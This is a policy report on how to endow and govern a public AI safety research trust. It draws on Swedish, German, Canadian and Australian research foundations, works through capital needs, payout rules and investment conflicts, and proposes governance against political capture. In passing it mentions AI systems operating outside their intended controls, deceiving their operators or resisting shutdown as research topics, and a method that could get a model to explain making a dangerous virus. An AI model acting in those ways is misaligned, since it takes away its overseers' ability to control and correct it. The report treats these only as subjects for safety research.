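The statutes also require the foundation to make sure that its grants only supplement other funding, which is another rule Australia's fund lacks. A university therefore isn't supposed to use a grant to replace its ordinary budget. The rule is hard to enforce because nobody can be sure what a university would have spent without the grant, but it gives the board a reason to refuse grants that would replace the university's own spending.

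### Which rules made a difference

Private-law ownership did most to protect the capital and its purpose. Sweden's government wanted to use the foundations' money and controlled parliament's agenda, but it changed who sat on the boards without changing the foundations' purposes. In Alberta, the province held the capital, so the government could keep the endowment and abolish the body that spent it.

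Ownership didn't protect the Swedish boards, though. The foundations still owned their money after ministers gained the power to choose every board member. A private foundation's independence depends on its appointment rules, and Sweden's government could change those without the boards' consent.

Appointments seem safest when two bodies with different interests must agree on them. In Germany, a change of government in Berlin affects only half of the board's appointments. Alberta's cabinet also had to appoint other people's nominees, which limited its choice of trustees. But it made the appointments itself and could get parliament to remove the whole board, and the nomination rules gave no one else the power to stop it.

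Fixed terms helped least. They may slow a government that replaces trustees one at a time, but Alberta's government abolished all the posts at once, and Sweden's gave itself the power to dismiss members. Custom also gave weak protection. Alberta's government praised its arm's-length arrangement for years before ending it, and the restraint that Sweden's government recommended in 2010 depends on later governments agreeing to it.

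The German case is encouraging but not conclusive. Lower Saxony benefits directly from the foundation, and German governments may be more reluctant than others to interfere with research. No one has seriously tried to take over the foundation, so it is hard to tell whether the voting rules discouraged politicians from trying or they would not have tried anyway.

### Do such bodies escape scrutiny?

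Rules that keep ministers out can also leave the public with no one to hold responsible. Canada's auditors general argued this forcefully about the country's research foundations. From 1997, the federal government paid billions of dollars to new foundations years before they would spend it. The first was the Canada Foundation for Innovation, which pays for research equipment and buildings and started with C$800 million. The government counted the money as spent when it paid the foundations, so it could use one year's surplus to fund grants made many years later.

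Sheila Fraser, then auditor general, called her 2002 chapter on such arrangements *Placing the Public's Money Beyond Parliament's Reach*. She objected that parliament had approved the payments but had little way to track the money afterwards. Her office couldn't audit most of the foundations, and ministers had few ways to step in if one went wrong. In a 2005 follow-up, Fraser found that the foundations' reporting had improved but the gaps in auditing remained.

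Parliament then authorized the auditor general to examine foundations that had received at least C$100 million in federal money. In 2006 it extended freedom-of-information law to several of them. Neither change gave ministers a say over individual grants.

Sweden's national audit office objected to the 2010 bill on similar grounds. It argued that the state would know even less about the foundations, which managed more than 17 billion kronor, if it stopped appointing most of their board members. The government replied that the foundations already followed the same openness rules as public agencies and that the scientific academies reviewed their work. But the bill would also have the academies nominate board members, and several foundations saw a conflict between the two roles. The government dismissed this concern too quickly, since academies may be reluctant to criticise people they nominated.

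But appointing the board is a poor substitute for an audit. In 2009, while the government still appointed every member, SSF held an expensive party for its fifteenth anniversary. The chair resigned after the press reported the cost, and an outside review by the academies concluded that the foundation's marketing met no real need.

The auditors' powers in Alberta and Germany also show that scrutiny doesn't require political control. Alberta's founding bill made the province's auditor general the foundation's auditor and required regular reports to the legislature, although it exempted the foundation's records from the rules for government records. Both the federal and state audit offices can audit the Volkswagen Foundation.

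Canada's wider audit powers proved useful in 2024. After whistleblowers complained about Sustainable Development Technology Canada, a clean-technology foundation, the auditor general, Karen Hogan, found that it had awarded C$59 million to ten ineligible projects and broken its own conflict-of-interest rules dozens of times. The government decided to close the foundation and move its work to the National Research Council, a federal agency.

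## How much capital would a public AI safety trust need, and how should it invest and spend?

No government appears to have a developed plan to endow AI safety research. The nearest proposal is *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026), by the president of the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. It suggests that AI companies and charitable foundations pay $250 million into an irrevocable trust. The trust would support 14 resident scholars and up to 30 visitors a year, at a cost of about $12 million. Donors would have no board seats and no veto.

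These scholars would study how to govern AI, for example whether companies' safety policies restrain them in practice. They wouldn't test AI models and would have only $300,000 a year for computing and data, so the plan is a poor guide to the cost of technical research. The budget also leaves little margin. Spending $12 million a year from a $250 million fund is a payout of 4.8 per cent, and the fund would have to earn that much after inflation to last for ever. At a 4 per cent payout, it would need $300 million.

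Wallsten borrows the legal structure from Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. Meta put $280 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, so at least one technology company has been willing to give up control of a large sum, though for a body with a narrow role.

Other proposals lack either the invested capital or the research. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* would have the leading AI companies pool money to pay outside assessors. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with AI risk, has worked on a Windfall Trust that would invest some of the wealth from AI to benefit everyone on earth, not to fund research. *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, a self-published plan for an intergovernmental laboratory, mentions an "initial endowment" of more than $15 billion, but most of it would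 be project finance, which investors expect to get back.

American think tanks have mostly asked for bigger yearly budgets. The Institute for Progress estimates that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, needs at least $84 million a year to do the work the government has given it. Its present budget is $15 million. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* puts the cost of an enlarged center at $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set it up.

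The size and rules of a government-endowed trust are therefore a matter of design reasoning, using these budgets and the experience of older funds.

### The capital behind a real budget

Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and researches how to make them safer, is a better guide to costs than a proposal because it already exists. In its spending plan, Britain's science department (DSIT, 2025) allocated the institute £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, and described the lower figure as enough to maintain current operations.

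Dividing a yearly budget by the payout rate gives the capital needed to sustain it.

| Yearly budget | Capital at 3% | Capital at 4% | Capital at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| £60 million (British plan for 2026–27) | £2.0 billion | £1.5 billion | £1.2 billion |
| £66 million (British budget for 2025–26) | £2.2 billion | £1.65 billion | £1.32 billion |
| £100 million (a possible British budget after the October 2026 increase) | £3.3 billion | £2.5 billion | £2.0 billion |
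| $84 million (Institute for Progress estimate) | $2.8 billion | $2.1 billion | $1.7 billion |
| $155 million (Federation of American Scientists, upper figure) | $5.2 billion | $3.9 billion | $3.1 billion |

The £100 million line rests on a guess about when the institute will receive new money. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute, on top of the £240 million planned for the four years to 2029–30. If the institute received the addition in equal parts over the last three of those years, its annual budget would rise to £100 million.

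A trust set up in October 2025 to match the £60 million plan would have looked too small within a year. The ordinary budget responded faster than an endowment could have. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reports that the government also found £40 million for a new unit to detect and deal with AI systems operating outside their intended controls. An endowment can protect a level of spending a government has already chosen, but it doesn't help much when the right level is rising quickly, unless the government keeps adding capital.

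The 5 per cent column is optimistic for a fund that has to keep up with inflation. Australia's Medical Research Future Fund has earned about 2.5 per cent a year after inflation, and the Future Fund, which is larger and takes more risk, has earned about 5 per cent. Japan's University Fund aims for 3 per cent. A trust that invested as cautiously as the Australian medical fund would need £2.4 billion, more than seven times what Nesta had in 2012, to pay out £60 million a year.

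The AI Security Institute's cash budget also leaves out much of its computing. The institute has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. If those machines last five years, they cost at least £300 million a year before electricity. A trust that had to rent a tenth of that capacity would pay £30 million a year, which would require another £750 million of capital at a 4 per cent payout. The institute may use much less than a tenth, but even a fiftieth would add £150 million to the capital required.

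The government could instead promise the trust time on public machines. That would be cheaper, but a later government could withdraw the promise even if it left the trust's capital alone. The institute also tests some models before release because AI companies let it, and no amount of capital would guarantee a trust the same access.

### For ever, or for ten years?

A spend-down fund can pay out far more each year than a perpetual one. If it starts with capital *C*, earns a real return *r* and pays out the same real amount at the end of each of *n* years, it can afford:

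*Yearly payout = C × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)*

At a 4 per cent real return, a £1 billion trust could spend £40 million a year for ever, about £74 million a year for twenty years, or £123 million a year for ten. A trust would need £1.5 billion to spend £60 million a year for ever, or £487 million to do so for ten years.

The ten-year fund also depends less on investment returns. If the real return were 2 per cent, the perpetual fund's payout would halve to £20 million, while the ten-year fund could still pay £111 million. With no real return, any payout would shrink the perpetual fund, but the ten-year fund could still pay £100 million.

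The capital a perpetual fund needs depends as much on how fast its costs grow as on its returns. If the cost of the same work rises faster than consumer prices by *g* a year, and the fund earns a real return of *r*, it needs the first year's budget divided by *r* − *g*, which becomes very large as *g* approaches *r*. The table shows the capital needed to keep up a programme that costs £60 million in its first year, at a 4 per cent real return.

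| Yearly change in costs, compared with inflation | Perpetual fund | Ten-year fund |
|---|---|---|
| 5% slower | £667 million | £397 million |
| The same | £1,500 million | £487 million |
| 2% faster | £3,000 million | £530 million |
| 3% faster | £6,000 million | £553 million |

Nobody can say with confidence which row is right for AI safety. The price of a given amount of computing has long been falling, but a laboratory that tests the newest models may need more of it each year. Staff costs could also rise or fall. The trust would compete for staff with AI companies, which can offer salaries that no public body would match. But AI systems may take over much of the research, which would shift spending from salaries to computing. A government that endows a perpetual fund commits £1.5 billion on the assumption that one row of this table is right, whereas a ten-year fund would need only modest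 changes whichever row proved right.

The stronger argument for spending down is that the most dangerous AI systems may arrive within ten years. If they do, a perpetual fund of £1 billion will have spent £400 million by then and will still hold its original capital, while the ten-year fund will have spent more than three times as much. Early research may also be worth more than the same research later, because safety methods are most useful before companies have built their products around other methods.

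However, the field may not be able to use the money that fast. Wallsten describes the pool of people for research on governing AI as thin, and Japan's University Fund has shown that a rich fund can wait a long time for suitable recipients. The AI Security Institute has a little over 100 technical staff, so £123 million a year would pay for a very different organisation. Building one takes years, so a ten-year fund might not reach full strength until it had to start planning its closure.

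Its staff would also start looking for other jobs well before the end. If the trustees wanted the work to continue, they would have to ask the government or the AI companies for more money, so they would have reason to avoid offending either in the last few years. Wallsten wants a perpetual fund partly because he expects useful theories of AI governance to take a decade or more to develop. The risks may also last longer than any one generation of models.

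A £1 billion trust would avoid the worst drawbacks of both approaches if it spent half its capital over ten years and kept the other half as a permanent endowment. The first half would pay £62 million a year and the second £20 million, so the trust would have £82 million a year in its first decade and £20 million a year afterwards, enough to keep a small expert staff. The government could decide near the end of the decade whether to add capital. The trust could also adopt the test Wallsten suggests for his institution, which its founders should redesign or abandon if its research hasn't informed any decision by a government or company after five years.

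A closing date also needs a rule to enforce it. Sweden's research foundations, which their founders expected to last about 15 years, still had large assets after 25. A trust created because the next ten years matter most would have failed if it, too, still held large assets long after it was meant to close.

### Three payout rules in the same six years

A perpetual trust needs a rule for how much to pay out as its investments rise and fall. The table shows a £1.5 billion fund over six years of invented returns, with a crash in the second year and a smaller fall in the fifth. The returns average 3.9 per cent a year before inflation.

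The first rule, a simplified Australian formula, multiplies £1.5 billion by the sum of the interest rate and 1.75 percentage points, then adds a tenth of the fund's surplus or subtracts a tenth of its shortfall. The second pays a fixed £60 million. The third pays 4 per cent of the fund's average value at the start of the current year and the previous two, assuming the fund was worth £1.5 billion before the first year. Payments leave the fund at the end of each year.

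| Year | Return (%) | Interest rate at start (%) | Interest formula (£ million) | Fixed sum (£ million) | Share of average (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.0 | 71 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | −15 | 3.0 | 79 | 60 | 61 |
| 3 | 15 | 0.5 | 10 | 60 | 58 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.5 | 28 | 60 | 57 |
| 5 | −5 | 2.5 | 70 | 60 | 56 |
| 6 | 12 | 4.0 | 77 | 60 | 58 |
| **Total paid** | | | **335** | **360** | **351** |
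| **Left in the fund** | | | **1,503** | **1,477** | **1,487** |

The totals are close, but a laboratory could not operate under the interest formula. After the crash, the central bank cuts its rate to 0.5 per cent, which reduces the first part of the formula to £34 million. The fund is then £237 million below its starting value, so the formula subtracts £24 million, leaving £10 million. The trust would have to dismiss most of its staff in the third year and hire again in the fifth, unless its board overrode the formula, as Australia's does.

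The fixed sum is the easiest to plan around, but at 2.5 per cent inflation the last £60 million would buy what £53 million bought in the first year. The payments also don't fall when the fund loses money. If a crash halved the fund to £750 million, £60 million would be 8 per cent of what remained, and the trust could eventually run out of money. Raising the payments with prices would preserve their value but increase this risk.

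If the trust pays out a share of its average value, the payment never changes by more than about £3 million from one year to the next in this example. This rule also can't exhaust the fund, because the payment shrinks with the capital. But payments lag behind changes in the fund's value. The lowest payment comes in the fifth year, three years after the crash, because the average still includes the low value that followed it. Averaging over more years would make the payments smoother but lengthen the delay. The trust could cover small dips from a reserve. Wallsten's budget sets aside $800,000 a year for one, partly because the Santa Fe Institute, an American research centre he takes as a model, ran deficits in 2022 and 2023.

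A simpler rule would work for the part of a trust that spends down. The trustees could pay out a tenth of the balance in the first year, a ninth in the second and so on, until they paid out whatever was left in the tenth. The payments would vary with the markets, but the fund would still close after ten years.

A finance ministry could hold back any of these payments if the law merely allowed them, as Australia's government has done with its medical fund. A law that required payment would make this harder, but the ministry could still limit a fixed sum by never raising it, and could limit payments under the interest formula if it controlled the formula's target return. A share of the trust's average value would be the hardest to hold back, if the law fixed the percentage and the trust itself held the money. Even then, the ministry could cut the AI Security Institute's ordinary budget by the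 amount the trust paid out.

British ministers would probably have a reason to try. DSIT still counts the NESTA Trust's spending in its budget, among costs that are hard to predict, even though a charity runs the trust. Payouts from an AI safety trust might therefore add to reported public spending, as payouts from the Medical Research Future Fund do in Australia.

### Shares in the companies it studies

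Several of the world's largest listed companies build AI models or sell the chips and data centres they run on, so any broad share portfolio is heavily invested in these companies. An AI safety trust with such a portfolio would make money when they did well, but its research might one day give governments a reason to restrict them.

This conflict is smaller than it may seem. If a £1.5 billion trust held 65 per cent of its money in shares, as in the model portfolio that limits the risk of Japan's fund, and a quarter of those shares were in AI developers and their suppliers, it would have about £244 million invested in those companies. If one of the trust's reports cut the value of every such company by a tenth, which is hard to imagine, the trust would lose £24 million. Under the averaging rule, its payout would eventually fall by about £1 million a year, or less than 2 per cent, which would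 give researchers little reason to bury a finding.

The appearance of a conflict of interest would be worse than the incentive itself. If the trust declared a model safe, critics could point out that it owned shares in the company that made the model. The incentive would also affect the trustees more directly than the researchers, because the trustees would answer for the fund's performance.

British public research already depends on AI companies in ways that give them more leverage than they would have over a trust that held their shares through an index fund. A company can decline to renew a gift or a credit, but it has no way to punish a shareholder who bought through an index fund. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, about a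 fifth of the project's total of just over £27 million. The project funds research on making AI systems do what their makers intend. HM Treasury also announced that the government's new AI biosecurity laboratory will get £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

The trust could refuse to own AI companies. The cost would depend on how their shares perform. If AI companies made up a quarter of the share index and beat the other companies by 10 percentage points a year, a portfolio without them would earn 2.5 points less than the index. On £975 million of shares, that would come to £24 million a year, or two-fifths of a £60 million budget. If AI companies lagged by 10 points instead, the trust would gain the same amount. Exclusion therefore adds risk more than it lowers the expected return. The trust would also have to pay someone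 to maintain the list of excluded companies.

The list of companies to exclude would be hard to draw up. The trust could easily leave out those that train the largest models, but many of them also sell advertising, software or online shopping, and some leading developers have been private companies with large listed shareholders. The trust would also have to decide whether to exclude chip makers and the companies that own data centres or supply them with power. The more companies it excluded, the less its portfolio would resemble the economy.

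Excluding AI companies' shares would also remove a useful hedge. If AI companies boom, they will probably bid up the salaries of the people the trust wants to hire, just when there is more for those people to study. A trust that owned the companies' shares would have more money when it needed it. But the hedge fails in the most important case, because a serious AI accident could bring down those shares just as demand for safety research jumped.

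The trust could hold **index funds at arm's length**. An outside manager would buy the whole market, and neither the trustees nor the researchers could choose what to hold or when to sell. Fees would be low and the hedge would remain. The trust would still profit from the companies it studied, so it would have to publish its holdings and accept some suspicion. It would also need a strict barrier between research and investment. The AI Security Institute sees some models before their release, and a trust with similar access could learn of a serious flaw before investors did. Its researchers shouldn't be able to pass that information to the manager or trade on it themselves.

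**Government bonds** would remove the direct stake in AI companies, but their lower return would mean that a perpetual fund needed much more capital. If inflation-linked bonds paid 2 per cent above inflation and a mixed portfolio earned 4 per cent, the trust would need £3 billion instead of £1.5 billion to pay out £60 million a year. A ten-year fund with the same payout would need £539 million instead of £487 million, or about 11 per cent more. The trust could buy bonds that matured as it needed the money, so it would know almost exactly what it could spend.

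Bonds may be a better investment now than when Australia and Japan set up their funds. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) reports that borrowing costs in all the G7 countries have risen to or near their highest levels in decades. This makes it more expensive for a government to raise the capital, but a trust that buys new bonds earns the higher interest.

If a British trust held British government bonds, the government would borrow money, give it to the trust, then borrow it back and pay the trust interest. The public would make no investment profit, and the trust would be a legally binding promise to pay for research. That may be enough for a ten-year fund, and an extra £52 million of capital is a reasonable price for avoiding market losses and the conflict over AI shares. Bonds would be too expensive for a perpetual trust, which would do better with index funds run by a manager who never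 sees the research.

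## Who should control a public AI safety trust?

Parliament, ministers and independent trustees should share control of a public AI safety trust. Parliament would write the trust's purpose into law, ministers would publish priorities for part of the money, and trustees whom no government could quickly replace would choose the grants. Sharing control would be slower and more awkward than ordinary ministerial control. The reason to accept that is that governments have already changed what their AI safety bodies do, mostly without passing a law.

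### How governments have changed their AI safety bodies

On 3 June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institute had opened under President Biden inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. The new center stayed there, but its mission changed. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the center would be industry's main point of contact in the government, compare American AI systems with those of rival countries, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

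The center would still test whether AI systems could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. But it would focus on "demonstrable risks", which makes it harder to justify research on harms that no system has yet caused. Carvao (2025) saw the new name as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competition.

In April 2026 the administration hired a director and dismissed him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In June the administration had reportedly told the center to stop publishing reports on what leading AI models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). By November CAISI had become the Center for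 Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*).

The latest name follows President Trump's campaign to call AI "super intelligence". *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the homeland security secretary correcting a reporter who said "AI" at a briefing about a nationwide halt to flights. A body's name matters less than its mission, but a body that has to adopt a president's vocabulary is badly placed to publish findings he dislikes.

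The center's funding is also uncertain. Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year, less than the $15 million in the Institute for Progress's figures and about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to establish the center in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year until 2032 and rename the center again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the sum insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount.

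Britain's institute has faced less disruption. When the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, ministers said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech, but it kept testing advanced models and has since received more money. It is still part of a government department, though the department seems to have changed. The institute's website places it in the science department, DSIT, while Narayan's *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), a speech by the AI minister, came from the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

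The institute's role may change again. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as on a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. A government that started to regulate AI might want the institute to enforce rules against the companies that now let it test their models. That could be a good decision, but it would be up to ministers.

An endowment alone would not have prevented any of these changes. If Congress had given the American institute a $2.1 billion endowment, Lutnick could still have renamed it and given it new tasks, and the administration could still have dismissed its director. The endowment might even have made matters worse, because a center with its own income could have ignored questions from Congress. Members began asking in August 2026 why the center had stopped publishing, and their best threat is to withhold next year's money.

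### A purpose written into law

The Act that creates the trust should define what the money is for, so that a minister can't change it by announcement. Sweden's research foundations kept their purposes even after the government took over their boards. The Act might refer to "research on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, and on detecting when they could". That wording defines the work by the harm to be prevented, because a law that described today's systems would soon be out of date.

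The main difficulty is that people disagree about what "safety" means. Some researchers use it to mean preventing discrimination and misinformation by systems already in use, others to mean stopping AI from helping people with weapons or hacking, and others to mean keeping AI systems under human control. If the statute defined the trust's purpose broadly, a government or a board could lawfully move all the money from one of these subjects to another. A narrow definition would prevent that, but it would also write one side of a scientific dispute into law, perhaps the wrong one.

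A reasonable middle course would be to give the trust a broad purpose and a list of subjects. The trustees would have to consider each subject every year and explain in public if they gave it nothing. They could add subjects, but only parliament could remove one. This wouldn't guarantee any subject a grant, and researchers would lobby hard to get onto the list, but at least someone would have to defend any decision to drop a subject.

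Someone must also be able to enforce the trust's purpose in court. *Regulating the Rorts* (Ng 2023), a study of Australian grant law, cites the constitutional lawyer Anne Twomey's point that legal challenges to grants are unlikely, because recipients are happy to have the money and other people usually have no right to sue. The Act should therefore give that right to the bodies that appoint the trustees. If every rejected applicant had it too, the trust could spend years in court. To limit litigation further, a challenge should concern only whether a grant fits the purpose, not whether it was the best use of the money.

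### Trustees whom no government can quickly replace

Nine trustees could serve single six-year terms, with three leaving every two years. The minister would appoint three, a cross-party parliamentary committee three, and the national academies of science and engineering three. Each of these three appointers would fill one seat in every round. A government that held office for four years would normally fill two seats through the minister. If it also controlled the committee, it would fill four, still short of a majority. Requiring two-thirds of the committee to agree on its appointments would give the opposition a say.

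This would prevent a takeover like Sweden's unless parliament changed the Act. The trustees would also appoint the director, so a minister couldn't dismiss one within days. But boards of this kind tend to attract people nobody objects to, and a trust in a fast-moving field may need someone bolder. New trustees will also often disagree with those an earlier government chose, which is partly intended but makes meetings slower.

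Fixed terms don't help if a government leaves the seats empty. Australia's medical research advisory board had only one member for more than six months in 2021. Each appointing body should therefore name a reserve whenever it appoints a trustee, and the reserve should take over automatically if the body hasn't chosen a successor within 60 days of the end of the term. A reserve named six years earlier may be out of date or have taken a job at an AI company by then, so each body would need to renew its choice every two years. A government that disliked its predecessor's reserve could prevent that person from taking over by appointing its own trustee on time.

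An American trust would need a different legal form. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not stop the president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar bodies without cause.

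A trust that only made grants might escape this ruling. The Court treated an agency as using executive power when it carries out a law "against private parties", for example by issuing binding rules or suing in federal court, and a research trust would do neither. According to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that some offices created by Congress have no executive power, but his examples were the federal courts and the Federal Reserve. In a separate case that day, the Court protected the Federal Reserve's governors because of its "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI trust couldn't claim.

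A private charity would be safer if the government didn't appoint most of its board. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Court treated Amtrak as part of the government for constitutional purposes, partly because the government kept the power to appoint most of its directors. Under the British-style plan, the minister and parliament would together choose six of the nine trustees. An American version would therefore have to give more seats to academies and other private bodies, which would leave voters with even less influence over it.

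The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress, if it preferred a public agency, could still require a quorum, a supermajority vote or Senate approval of appointments. Each would restrain a president but could also leave the agency unable to act. For example, an opposition that controlled the Senate could refuse to confirm anyone until the board lacked a quorum.

### Priorities, but not recipients

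Ministers should have one formal way to steer the trust. Every two years they would publish priorities for up to a third of its grants, and the trustees would have to publish a plan for meeting them. Ministers would not approve individual calls for applications, choose the assessors or see the applications.

That is stricter than the Grattan Institute's proposal for Australian grants. *New politics* (Wood, Griffiths and Stobart, 2022) would let a minister who disliked the recommended recipients rewrite and republish the selection criteria, but not change the shortlist. This rule suits a programme with hundreds of possible applicants, such as one for sports clubs. But so few teams research AI safety that a minister who writes the criteria can often predict the winner, as with the Burnie grant.

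Wood and colleagues found no evidence of political favouritism in the programmes that limited ministers' discretion. This is encouraging, although governments may be more willing to accept such limits on programmes that would win them few votes anyway.

The trust should also publish any request that a minister's office makes outside the formal priorities. A committee of the Parliament of Australia made a similar recommendation for grant programmes, whose guidelines would set a deadline for letters from members of parliament and explain how they could support an applicant. Publishing requests would have exposed the Burnie proposal, which went straight to the health minister's office. Ministers could still contact trustees privately, so the rule would work only if trustees were willing to disclose those requests.

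Limiting ministers to setting priorities can cause delays. A government that learned of a new danger just after publishing its list would have to persuade the trustees to fund the research or pay for it from its own budget. A stronger objection is that a third is an arbitrary share, and an elected government may reasonably want more. But the board would be only an advisory committee if ministers could steer all the money, and ministers would have more reason to abolish it if they could steer none.

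### Competition, exceptions and reports

The trust should award grants by open competition unless the need is urgent. Competition makes it harder to favour a friend and gives unknown teams a chance. But it takes up researchers' time and favours organisations with professional grant writers. Short first-round proposals would reduce both problems.

Urgent grants need a separate channel because AI research can go out of date before a committee finishes reviewing applications. A trust with £60 million a year could set aside 5 per cent, or £3 million, for grants of up to £500,000 that last no more than a year. Recipients would have to compete for any further money. Three trustees could approve each grant within days, and an official from outside the trust would check the paperwork afterwards.

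The Australian committee would also allow direct grants where there are only a few suitable recipients. An AI safety trust should reject that exception, because officials could apply it to almost every topic in the field. If only two teams can do the work, the trust can ask both for a proposal. If only one is known, an open call costs little and may reveal another abroad. The best objection to the cap is that an emergency might need far more than £3 million. In that case the government should pay from its ordinary budget, which is well suited to emergencies.

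For every exception, the trust should publish who proposed the grant, who approved it and why it couldn't wait. The Australian committee wanted similar explanations posted online within three months of a minister overruling officials. Wood and colleagues propose publishing each exception with the results of the grant round and having the finance minister report to parliament at least every three months.

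Publication may not be enough, though. Ng argues that audits and parliamentary inquiries expose the misuse of grants but don't deter it. One Australian minister resigned over biased sports grants in the 1990s, and another after a similar scandal over grants made before the 2019 election. The first scandal was very public, but it didn't prevent the second.

The manager who holds the trust's capital should therefore release money for new grants only when the trust's accounts, grant list and explanations are up to date. Australia's first report on the medical fund's priorities reached parliament ten months after the priorities expired, and the grants continued in the meantime.

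Existing grants would continue under this rule, so that researchers don't lose their salaries because an administrator missed a deadline. The trust would meet its duty by publishing the report itself, without waiting for a minister or parliament, so a hostile minister couldn't stop the money by refusing to accept a report. Staff might still publish thin reports on time instead of useful ones a little late, and only an auditor could do much about that.

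All these rules belong in the trust's own Act. Ng found that Australia's government-wide grant rules did not bind government bodies set up as separate corporations, which she calls a significant loophole. The parliamentary committee wanted to close it by applying the rules to those bodies by default. A trust designed to be independent of ministers would probably be a separate corporation too, so it could unintentionally be exempt from the ordinary rules against favouritism.

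### Experts, companies and secrets

Few people both understand advanced AI well enough to judge a research proposal and have no stake in the result. Suppose a country has 60 qualified assessors. If 25 work for AI companies or own shares in them, and another 25 are applying for the trust's grants, only ten remain. Those ten would have to complete 30 assessments each in a round of 100 applications, if every application were assessed three times.

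Foreign assessors would help, because most of them wouldn't be competing for the money. But the same few companies employ and fund researchers in many countries, so excluding everyone with a connection to them would leave almost nobody to assess applications. The trust should instead set restrictions that depend on the type of conflict. Company employees could answer factual questions in writing but not score applications. Applicants could assess funding calls they hadn't entered. Anyone who scored an application would have to publish their shareholdings, grants and recent employers.

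There are only nine trustees, so the rules for them should be stricter. They shouldn't hold AI company shares directly, or take grants from the trust or money from AI companies during their terms or for two years afterwards. That would rule out some of the best-qualified candidates, who may hold most of their savings in a former employer's shares. But most trustees don't need to be AI researchers. Someone who has run a drug trial or investigated air crashes can tell whether a committee has tested a claim properly.

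Trust staff could also favour applicants by choosing sympathetic assessors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) addresses a similar problem in safety testing, where AI companies test their own models or choose the firms that do. It proposes a federal clearinghouse, funded by industry fees, that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies. A trust could adapt this by drawing its assessors at random from an approved list. Random selection would sometimes produce poor matches, so staff would need the power to reject an assessor for a published reason, such as lack of expertise.

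AI companies may offer the trust money. It could accept gifts to its general funds, up to perhaps a tenth of its yearly spending, as long as the donor had no say over topics or recipients. A company that wanted more safety research could still help fund it, but couldn't endanger the trust by ending its donations.

Access to unreleased models is a harder problem. A company could give access to a friendly team and refuse a critical one, or withdraw access after an embarrassing result. The trust should ask companies to offer the same terms to every team it funds, and it should publish any refusal. A company might then offer no access at all, which would hurt the research more than the company. Only a law requiring companies to give access would solve this problem.

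Companies sometimes want a strong public tester. OpenAI, for example, has asked policymakers to give the American center more money and support. It may want better testing, and it may also prefer one federal tester to many state regulators. Whatever its motives, a center that depends on a company's lobbying for its budget has a reason to stay on good terms with that company.

Some findings should stay secret, at least for a while. If researchers find a method that gets an AI system to explain how to produce a dangerous virus, publishing it could help an attacker. But officials can use security as an excuse to hide awkward results. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, a White House office declined to release key documents about the government's voluntary testing scheme, even though it had reached an agreement with a non-profit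 group that had sued for them.

The trust should therefore publish the recipient, amount and general subject of every grant, even when it withholds a result. Three trustees with security clearance would approve each decision to withhold, which would expire after a year unless they renewed it. They would show the full result to a parliamentary committee. Outside scientists still could not check the work, and the government would decide who got security clearance. The trust could limit the second problem by seeking clearance for all nine trustees when they joined, before anyone knew which findings would be controversial.

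### If a government wanted to stop one topic

Suppose a British trust pays out £60 million a year, of which £9 million goes to research on whether AI systems could deceive their operators or resist being shut down. A new government thinks this work is speculative and frightens investors. It wants the trust to spend the money on protecting AI systems from foreign hackers instead. The table shows what would happen if the trust had all the rules proposed here.

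| What the government tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| A minister tells the trust's director to end the programme | The director refuses, because the trustees are in charge, and the trust publishes the request |
| Ministers leave the topic out of their published priorities | The rules allow this, but the priorities apply to no more than £20 million |
| Ministers appoint trustees who dislike the topic | They fill two of the nine seats in four years, or four if they also control parliament's committee |
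| Ministers leave seats empty so that the board can't meet | The reserves take the seats after 60 days |
| Friendly trustees make urgent grants for the government's preferred research | They can spend up to £3 million a year, and must publish their reasons |
| Officials refuse to accept the trust's annual report | The money continues, because the trust has published the report itself |
| The government ends the AI Security Institute's own work on the topic | The rules don't prevent this |
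| AI companies stop giving the researchers access to their models | The trust can publish the refusal but can't reverse it |
| Parliament changes the Act and removes the topic from the list | The rules don't prevent this |

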